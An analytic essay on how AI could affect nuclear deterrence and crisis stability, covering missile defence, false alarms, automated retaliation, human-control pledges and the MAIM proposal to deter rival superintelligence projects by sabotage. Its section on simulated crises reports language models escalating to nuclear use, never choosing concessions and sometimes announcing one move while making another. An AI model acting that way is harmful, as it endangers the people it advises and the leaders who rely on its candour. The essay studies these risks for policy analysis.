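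Golden Dome is the American programme for a national missile defence. President Trump ordered work on it in January 2025, and that May he said it would cost about $175 billion and be ready before his term ends in January 2029. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, which the United States considered in the 1980s as Brilliant Pebbles and later dropped because of their cost. Winter-Levy mentions a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, 20 times Trump's figure, for a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale wrote in June 2026 that the country was still pursuing the new system, and in late 2026 it has no defence that could stop a large Russian or Chinese attack.

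Fearon points out that a state facing a near-perfect missile defence could still deliver nuclear weapons by smuggling small bombs into the rival's territory or releasing underwater drones near its ports.

### Whether AI undermines mutual assured destruction

James Johnson is one of the best-known scholars to argue that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. In earlier articles he warned that drone swarms could help find missile submarines and mobile launchers. According to Rendall and colleagues, his book *AI and the Bomb* (2023) also treats AI as a powerful tool for breaking into the networks that carry nuclear orders.

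An attack on those networks could stop retaliation even if the attacker found no launchers, and it could affect every launcher at once. But its effects would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender repaired the damage. Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain is destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for ordering retaliation.

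Pimpale makes the most detailed economic case that AI could make a first strike feasible. He argues that a first strike has so far been physically possible but too expensive. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment to about a tenth. The leading country could then build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors faster than its rival could afford to respond.

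His figures don't quite support this. He finds that research and administration make up 50 to 70 percent of spending at two American rocket companies. If AI made both free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall to a tenth, building and launching the rockets would also have to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale replies that components are also overpriced. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

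His example of missile defence, in which a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, has the same problem. Cutting the interceptor's cost to a tenth would only match the cost of the missile, and reaching the $100,000 he imagines would require cutting it to a hundredth.

The RAND analyst Edward Geist doubts that money or computing power would be enough to find all of the defender's weapons. According to Fearon's summary of Geist's 2023 book, combining data from many sensors to do this may be a problem that no computer could solve, because too much information is missing and the number of possibilities grows too fast. The defender can keep adding possibilities by using more decoys. Fearon agrees with Geist, at least where the defender has prepared its forces well.

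AI can also help the defender deceive an attacker. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that underwater drones could imitate the sound of a missile submarine, or that AI could insert false images into an enemy's satellite feed. Fetter and Sankaran add that large numbers of small satellites would make it harder to cut off a state's communications and warning of attack.

The two sides also make different assumptions about sensors and decoys. Pimpale assumes that many cheap sensors will add up to a continuous picture, and says little about deception. Fearon and Geist expect the picture to have gaps that the attacker can't measure. They also assume that deception will stay cheap, even for a state whose AI is worse than its rival's. Hanging netting over a road, for example, is a simple countermeasure that doesn't require AI.

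Their assumptions about time matter most. Pimpale thinks a large AI lead could let one country finish its projects before the other could respond. Fearon expects long delays, because even a brilliant design has to be manufactured and soldiers trained to use it, and the rival can use that time. Lalwani concedes that a very sudden jump in AI could change her conclusion.

A defender may also respond slowly. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Some historians think the Soviet navy was slow to adapt. But an American first strike would also have had to destroy the Soviet Union's bombers and land-based missiles.

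Fearon's side seems to have the better case about Russia and the United States over the next decade or so, but its case is weaker for small arsenals. If a state has only 20 launchers, an attacker with a 99 percent success rate against each has an 82 percent chance of destroying them all. North Korea, whose submarines are few and noisy, has more to fear from better tracking than Russia does.

### When states believe their weapons are vulnerable

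Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, regardless of what it can actually do. Suppose a state wants 10 launchers to survive a first strike. If it thinks an attacker would destroy 90 percent of them, it needs 100 launchers. If it later believes AI has raised that figure to 95 percent, it needs 200, and at 99 percent it needs 1,000.

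If the state is wrong and a first strike would still destroy only 90 percent of its 1,000 launchers, then 100 would survive, ten times as many as it wanted. Its rival sees 1,000 launchers and may not believe that they are only for retaliation. This kind of error could last longer than the missile gap did, because satellites could not correct it.

A state can respond by building more launchers, hiding its existing ones better or keeping more submarines at sea. It can also adopt launch on warning, which needs no new warheads, but its leaders would then have only minutes to decide whether an alarm was real. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that governments may be less willing to cut their land-based missiles and bombers if they no longer trust their submarines to survive.

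Doubt can also restrain an attacker. The Modern War Institute essay argues that widespread deception could encourage arms racing but also make a first strike less tempting, because the attacker would not know which weapons it had missed. Fearon thinks a calmly planned first strike is unlikely for the same reason, and worries more about what two frightened governments might do in a crisis.

### How far AI explains Russian and Chinese forces

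Lieber and Press were already warning in 2006 that mutual assured destruction was ending, as American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes. That was years before the recent advances in AI, so a state that has feared a first strike since then may have been worried about something other than AI.

In March 2018, Russia's President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including the Poseidon underwater drone, as a response to American missile defences and to the American withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that had limited them. AI may help Poseidon steer itself across an ocean, but Russia did not cite AI as its reason for building the drone.

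China's build-up is larger and harder to explain. In 2021, researchers found about 300 new missile silos in satellite images of its northern deserts. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024. The Chinese government says only that it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires.

Fear of better tracking may have played a part. If China doubted that its missile trucks could stay hidden, it would have reason to build silos, because missiles in silos can fire quickly on warning. The Pentagon thinks China is moving towards launch on warning. But American missile defence, precise conventional missiles and a possible war over Taiwan would also give China reason to build silos. In a joint statement in May 2025, China and Russia called Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, deeply destabilising. On this evidence,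 AI is at most a minor cause of either country's build-up so far.

China is also looking for ways to find other countries' submarines. The Modern War Institute essay reports that Chinese analysts have discussed using large groups of underwater drones to track American missile submarines through narrow waters. In testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Horowitz (2026) described Chinese work on such drones and on an undersea programme called Transparent Oceans, but called his conclusions tentative because so little information is public. If the United States added warheads or submarines and its planning documents cited those drones as the reason, that would be good evidence that AI was driving a nuclear build-up.

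## How speed and automation affect a crisis

A government that doubts it could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons may still strike first if it is sure enough that the rival is about to attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two governments that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. The essay, reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

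### How much fear it takes to strike first

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, calculated how strong this fear has to be. Suppose a state values peace at 0, striking first at −40 and being struck first at −100. If it thinks the probability of an attack is p, waiting is worth −100p on average and striking is worth −40, so striking looks better once p exceeds 40 percent. Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". It equals the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first, both measured relative to peace.

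| Situation | No nuclear attack | Striking first | Being struck first | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0 | −40 | −100 | 40% |
| AI makes a first strike less costly | 0 | −20 | −100 | 20% |
| The state is losing a conventional war | −15 | −40 | −100 | 29% |
| Both of these changes | −15 | −20 | −100 | 6% |
| The rival's forces are well hidden | 0 | −95 | −100 | 95% |

A government that thinks its rival is 30 percent likely to attack would wait in the starting case. It would attack if AI raised the payoff from its own first strike to −20, even though its rival's intentions had not changed.

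Ellsberg used the threshold to criticise weapons that seem to strengthen deterrence. His example was American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. They would do little to blunt a Soviet surprise attack, which could destroy them on the ground, but they would make an American first strike much more damaging. Soviet leaders would then have more to lose by waiting and more reason to expect an attack. AI that tracks a rival's missile trucks could have the same two effects, even if its owner wanted it only for defence.

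Schelling was surprised to find that fear does not build up gradually between two governments that calculate coolly and know each other's chances of attacking irrationally. In his example, each side attacks if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to attack. If each has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally, both decide to wait, and the risk from each stays at 20 percent. If one side's chance rises above 50 percent, the other decides to attack, the first side knows this, and war is certain.

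Governments that fear an attack can make each other more afraid by adjusting their warning systems. Making a warning system less likely to miss an attack usually makes it more likely to mistake something harmless for one. A frightened government will accept weaker evidence before it retaliates, which raises its chance of attacking by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same.

This works like Richardson's model of arms races. Suppose each side starts a crisis with a 2 percent chance of attacking by mistake, and raises that chance by half a percentage point for every point in the other's. Both chances settle at 4 percent. If each side adds 0.9 points instead, both chances climb to 20 percent, enough to bring a state to the lower threshold in the second row of the table.

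### Warning time and false alarms

AI can also change a government's estimate of the danger. Suppose leaders in a crisis think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack on any given night. Their warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 quiet night in 1,000. In a million nights there would be about 990 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so an alarm would have about a 50 percent chance of being real. In calmer times, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of attack, the same alarm would have only about a 1 percent chance of being real.

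Time lets people check whether an alarm is real. If a second, independent sensor with an error rate of 5 percent detects nothing, the chance that the crisis alarm is real falls from 50 percent to 5 percent. Leaders who have to decide before the second report arrives must act while the chance is still 50 percent. Once missiles are in the air, firing can no longer prevent the attack, so the consequences differ from those in the table. But a government that expects to lose its weapons on the ground still has a strong reason to fire before it can be sure the attack is real.

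Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a warning and choose a response, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The article argues that hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than 10 minutes. That probably overstates the change for a country with early-warning satellites, which can detect the heat of the rocket that launches the glider. The article may also overstate AI's role, since Russia put its Avangard glider into service in 2019, before most of the recent progress in AI. It is more persuasive about how haste affects judgment. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them.

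Better warning could make a crisis calmer. Suppose AI cuts the false alarms in the example to 1 night in 10,000. Leaders then face a tenth as many false alarms, but each alarm is more convincing because it now has a 91 percent chance of being real. This is an improvement if the system is as good as its makers believe. But if the actual false-alarm rate is still 1 in 1,000, leaders will be 91 percent sure when they should be 50 percent sure. Nobody can train or test such a system on real nuclear attacks between great powers, since there have been none. People also tend to trust machines too much (automation bias), especially under stress.

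The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 show that people can catch a warning system's errors. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning computer. Fighters took off. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, found that none had detected any missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

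On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. He later explained that a real American first strike would not begin with five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket flames.

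A machine could have made the check that ended the 1979 alarm, since it only required comparing one set of sensors with another. Petrov's reasoning would have been harder to automate because it drew on an idea of how a war would start. The small number of missiles on his screen was strong evidence of a false alarm. If an alarm had a 50 percent chance of being real, but only 1 real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles and half of false alarms would show so few, the chance would fall to about 2 percent. A programmer could write that rule, but only after thinking of the case. Petrov's decision doesn't show that people are reliable, because another officer might have believed the screen.

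The Soviet Union also had a computer program, VRYAN, that estimated the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. Its biased estimates contributed to a scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. A program that makes an attack look too likely can be dangerous even if, like VRYAN, it cannot launch weapons.

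### Automatic retaliation and the dead hand

A threat of nuclear retaliation is hard to believe when carrying it out would bring disaster on the country that made it. Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automatic launch systems come closer to removing the choice to back down than older methods do. When a leader makes a public threat or gives officers authority to fire, somebody can still decide not to launch.

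The same feature makes reassurance harder, as it did with the drones on the disputed island, because a faulty sensor could set off the system even if the rival obeys. Suppose the rival puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 18 percent, and would have reason to strike if the chance of any attack passed 20 percent. If it also sees a 5 percent chance that the automatic system will fire by mistake, the total rises to about 22 percent, which is above that threshold.

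Perimeter, the partly automatic Soviet system for ordering retaliation, is also called the "dead hand". It worked like this:

1. Once somebody had switched it on, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership.
3. If the link was dead, it assumed that the leaders were too, and passed authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

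The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 would not have triggered the dead hand, because no bomb had exploded. A system that fires on a radar or satellite warning would be far more dangerous. The dead hand may even have made the Soviet Union less likely to fire in haste, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait for better evidence. People who had worked on the system later said that reducing this risk was one of its purposes.

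But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, and Western analysts did not describe it publicly until the early 1990s. It therefore did little to deter the United States, because a commitment can deter an opponent only if the opponent knows about it.

In 2019 the defence writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested that the United States might need its own automated system for ordering retaliation, because faster weapons could destroy its command network before anyone gave the order. Two former American officials discuss the idea in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, which says that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not. The difference makes sense if American submarines would survive a first strike and still receive orders.

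### Experiments on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. In September 2023 they asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version of the scenario, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read a second version in which he explicitly threatened a nuclear strike. About half were told that Putin would make the final decision, and the rest that a computer would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

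An explicit threat changed participants' views whether or not it was automated. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 percent to 56 percent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 percent to 45 percent. Automation added to the effect. Participants who read about the computer put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and 20 percent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 percent of the Putin group.

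In February 2024 the researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people, without the sentence stressing that a computer "rather than Putin" would decide. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

Schwartz and Horowitz then put the milder wording to 117 members of the British Parliament in October 2024, and each MP read both the computer and the Putin versions. Automation made almost no difference to the MPs' estimates of the likelihood of nuclear use, which averaged 39 percent for the computer and 38.5 percent for Putin. Yet the MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat than Putin's. The researchers suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a machine that nobody could bargain with, or may have expected backing down to be easier to explain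 to voters.

The experiment also gives some evidence about reassurance, which matters because people who expect a launch anyway have less reason to give in. In the first public sample, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake, even if NATO obeyed, by more than 13 percentage points. Among MPs, the difference was less than 2 points and could easily have been due to chance.

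All three groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the computer was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this to its rival without exposing the system to attack or hacking. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a threat that people already believe is automatic, and creating that belief is the hardest part. The results give a government some reason to want such a system, but the evidence is weakest for the politicians who would have to respond to it.

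### Language models in simulated crises

In 2020 the RAND Corporation published the results of a wargame in which people played governments whose forces relied heavily on autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended, and RAND warned that machines might be worse than people at noticing when an opponent was trying to de-escalate. Because this was a single game with human players, it is more useful for identifying possible dangers than for measuring them.

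In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors used language models as the decision-makers instead. They tested five models, the most advanced of which was GPT-4, by having each in turn control eight invented countries in simulations. All five tended to escalate, sometimes abruptly. Those models are now several generations old.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear superpowers through crises over issues such as a threatened ally or a scarce resource. Every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced its intentions, and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender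 to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. All-out nuclear war was rarer, with Gemini choosing it once and GPT-5.2 reaching it twice when simulated accidents made its already extreme moves worse. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes.

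AI Frontiers reports this result as models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which is misleading. Games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a game counted toward the 95 percent if either side made even one tactical strike.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Without a time limit, GPT-5.2 lost all four games against other models, mostly by holding back. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and used nuclear weapons in all eight. This fits Ellsberg's threshold, which falls when a state expects to lose without a nuclear attack. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. Some leaders' instructions also said that the opportunity might not come again, which is a strong hint to act.

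Recognising mutual fear did not reliably prevent escalation. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate. In another, it described a dangerous spiral and then ordered a large nuclear campaign, arguing that backing down would look weak.

No human teams played Payne's games, so the 95 percent figure can't be compared directly with human play. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But people don't always show restraint in wargames either. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series of wargames in which some groups could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command network. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of those groups launched a nuclear attack.

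### From simulated leaders to AI advice

Payne's games cannot show how often a real government would use nuclear weapons. The models in the games made the final decisions, lost nothing if their countries were destroyed, and had been told what counted as winning. A president who asks a model for advice also hears from generals, diplomats and allies, and can reject what the model suggests. In addition, a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its choice.

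Tests of AI models can reveal faults that would matter in an adviser. A model might be so sensitive to framing that it gives much more aggressive advice when an official adds a deadline to a question. It might also fail to suggest concessions. Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey, which were exposed in the way Ellsberg had criticised. If a model drew up a president's options and left out every concession, the president might never consider a similar bargain.

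A better test would give the same crisis to many teams of experienced officials, provide half the teams with an AI adviser, and compare their decisions. It should also vary the time limit, because people may accept a machine's advice more readily when they don't have time to check it.

### Promises to keep humans in control

AI Frontiers argues that no leader would hand over the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI, because politicians trust their own judgement and authoritarian rulers guard their power even more closely. It cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that any government plans to let a language model launch missiles. But the dead hand shows that an authoritarian government was willing to automate part of the process for use if its leaders were dead.

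The United States, the United Kingdom, France and China have publicly committed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In a 2022 paper on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the first three promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The paper did not mention AI. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An American defence act for fiscal 2025 also calls for a human in the loop.

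The 2024 statement is narrower than the 2022 one because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, thinks the less obvious danger lies in this information. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But AI in intelligence and targeting software such as Maven could shape what a president believes, perhaps without the president knowing. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping it subordinate to people.

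Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in September 2026. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the Chinese account of their meeting affirmed that AI must stay under human control. The American account announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither measure includes enforcement or verification. If an AI system attacked a rival's computers without orders, the government responsible could still use the channel to say so before the rival retaliated, though the rival would have to believe it.

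Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not parties to any of these commitments. In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution calling for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems, but Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* says no nuclear-armed state supported it. The Russian outlet also cites a South China Morning Post report that Russia, China and the United States were discussing an agreement on human control around a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. Russia's agreement would matter most because Russia has the largest nuclear arsenal and reportedly still has the dead hand.

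Governments could also interpret the same promise differently. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University that the United States and China agree on what "meaningful human control" means. Jiang also wants both countries to bar AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. An officer with two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is technically in control, but cannot do what the officers of 1979 did.

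War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) proposes a numerical limit on the chance of an accidental launch, similar to the limits that regulators set for nuclear power stations. Even a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year, which sounds strict, would leave a single country with an almost 5 percent chance of an accidental launch over 50 years. It would also be hard to show that a system met the limit. Engineers can test a power station's pumps until they fail, but nobody can measure how a warning system and its operators would behave in a nuclear crisis that has never happened.

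## Threatening sabotage to stop a rival's AI programme

Promises to keep humans in control cover how a state uses the AI it already has, so they do little to reassure a government that fears what its rival is about to build. Lonergan thought AI development was harder to deter than AI use. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is still the best-known proposal for deterring development. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, introduced it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

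### How MAIM is supposed to work

Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage would deter any state from seeking sole control of superintelligence. In practice, the United States and China would threaten each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear deterrents. A state that lost control of its system would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, whichever outcome they expected.

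Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, most want to deter what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers. A small lead could then grow into a very large one.

The saboteur would start with mild measures and move to harsher ones if the rival carried on:

1. Spies find out how far the rival's project has got.
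2. Agents or hackers damage it secretly, for example by spoiling a training run.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centres.
4. Missiles or drones destroy data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. The saboteur threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds grimmer possibilities, including the assassination of leading researchers and a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would burn out electronics across the country.

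Several measures are supposed to keep this from turning into a war. Governments would discuss which projects they regard as intolerable, and let each other inspect data centres. They would build the largest data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. They would also avoid protecting these data centres too well. The 1972 treaty on missile defences rested on a similar idea, since it left each superpower's cities exposed to the other's missiles.

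### Why MAIM is not a version of MAD

Despite the similar name, MAIM differs on almost every point from mutual assured destruction, which depends on weapons that can survive a first strike.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress towards superintelligence |
| What the response does | Punishes the attack | Stops the project before it succeeds |
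| What each side has to detect | Missiles in flight | Research inside companies and laboratories |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | Data centres |
| How long it has to last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can set up something more stable |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including an unmistakable trigger, a known attacker and near-certain retaliation. They find each missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test because MAIM is preemption, not retaliation, and they compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the victim doesn't need to know who attacked, because a company that expects its project to be sabotaged has less reason to start.

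The point about anonymous attacks is correct within limits, but it is hard to reconcile with the escalation ladder. An attack cannot serve as a warning to stop if the targeted government doesn't know who carried it out or mistakes the damage for an ordinary fault.

"Preemption" is also a generous term for most maiming attacks. Strategists usually call an attack preemptive if it forestalls an enemy who is about to strike, and preventive if it forestalls a shift in power that might matter later. A rival that is training a model is not about to strike, so most of these attacks would be preventive. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that a bid for total dominance is close to an act of war.

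In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. He writes that peace between the superpowers rested on neither being able to gain from striking first, whereas under MAIM states would constantly threaten to strike first as a matter of policy. By Cold War strategists' definition of crisis stability, this arrangement is less stable.

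### How likely sabotage has to be

Suppose that state A values success in building superintelligence at 100 and holding back at 0, and loses 50 if state B sabotages its project. If p is the chance that B detects and successfully sabotages the project, the expected value of racing is 100(1 − p) − 50p, or 100 − 150p. This is negative only if p is more than two-thirds. If B has an 80 percent chance of detecting the project and an 80 percent chance of sabotaging it once detected, p is 64 percent, which is slightly too low to deter A. B would need a chance of about 82 percent at each step.

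More generally, the threshold is the gain from success divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from sabotage.

| Situation | Gain from success | Loss if sabotaged | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| The prize is ten times as large | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| Sabotage costs A little more than holding back | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| B also attacks targets unrelated to AI | 100 | 200 | 33% |

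The second row is a problem for MAIM because the prize is enormous under MAIM's own premises. David Abecassis makes this objection in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. He argues that if success means permanent security and failure means subjugation, the threat of a delay is unlikely to stop a determined government. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but race anyway because they fear defeat more.

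Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise the difficulty in the third row. A state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well continue. Its choice also depends on the value of holding back. If A is sure that B will race whatever A does, and thinks losing to B is as bad as being sabotaged, racing is the better choice unless sabotage is certain. MAIM can therefore deter A only if A also believes that somebody would stop B.

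The option in the fourth row avoids this problem, but it replaces deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably need deterrence by punishment to work, and that this would make it much more dangerous.

Governments may be easier to deter than these figures suggest, because they often dislike gambling with large sums. Abecassis accepts that a high chance of losing a huge investment could deter a cautious leader even if the average payoff favoured racing. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat would be useful even against a state that raced regardless. That state would have to spend money on protecting its data centres instead of on research. It might also choose slower methods to avoid provoking an attack, and if it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would learn what it intended. But a state might protect its data centres only because it was afraid,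 and its rivals could then misread its intentions.

### What the saboteur risks

B also has to want to carry out its threat. Suppose B thinks A's project has a 30 percent chance of letting A dominate B, and counts that outcome as a loss of 100. B's expected loss from waiting is then 30. Sabotage that works 80 percent of the time reduces that loss by 24. But A may retaliate, and B might count a war between nuclear powers as a loss of 500. Sabotage is worth the risk only if it adds less than 4.8 percentage points (24 divided by 500) to the chance of such a war.

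| B's estimate of the chance that the project leads to domination | Largest added risk of war worth taking if sabotage works 80% of the time | The same if it works 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 60% | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 16% | 8% |

A leader who thought domination was as bad as nuclear war would accept five times these risks. Still, the table shows why it is easier to threaten hacking than bombing. States constantly hack each other without going to war. Openly bombing a nuclear superpower is much rarer, and when Ukraine struck bomber bases deep inside Russia, the two countries were already at war.

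Even hacking carries some nuclear risk. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of that response. In defence of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as evidence that vague threats can deter. They say it has helped protect the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly what would provoke a nuclear reply. But if the threat deters attacks on the grid, it should also deter attacks on American data centres, which would weaken MAIM.

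Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubt that the saboteur could do enough damage. According to Mazarr's account of their argument, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects depend on a few enormous data centres, which are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat. They add that companies guard their secrets poorly and that states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. This is a fair description of AI development in 2025, but a frightened government could try to fix all of these weaknesses.

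Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, MAIM would have to rely on the threat of missile attack. The saboteur would be left with the options most likely to start a war. For this reason, Delaney suggests that a government that favours MAIM should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. That would conflict with AI companies' need to keep out terrorists and thieves.

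### Whether rivals would notice in time

The 30 percent in the example was arbitrary, and B's intelligence services might struggle to supply anything better. Suppose they watch 100 large AI projects, of which 5 are serious bids for superintelligence. They correctly identify 4 of the 5 but also mistake a tenth of the harmless projects for serious bids. They would then flag 13 or 14 projects, and only about 30 percent of those would be serious bids. If B attacked every flagged project, most of the attacks would hit ordinary businesses, and B would miss one dangerous project.

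Jason Ross Arnold explains in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) why better figures would be hard to get. Satellites and customs records can reveal data centres and chips, but progress also comes from new algorithms, which leave no such trace. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending far less than American companies spend on comparable models, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Research is spread over many companies and sites. Each government also has reason to hide its progress or lie about it, and the spying that MAIM requires is hard to distinguish from stealing secrets to win the race.

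Arnold worries most that a breakthrough might go from discovery to use before anyone abroad understood it. Each side could then reason, as in Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar, that its rival would attack as soon as it suspected a breakthrough, and decide to attack first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr predict a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's research with near-paranoia.

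Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They say intelligence services will spy on AI projects and prepare to disrupt them either way, and that inspections and agreed warnings would at least reduce the mistakes. They also say that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Abecassis thinks it could be too fast to identify and stop.

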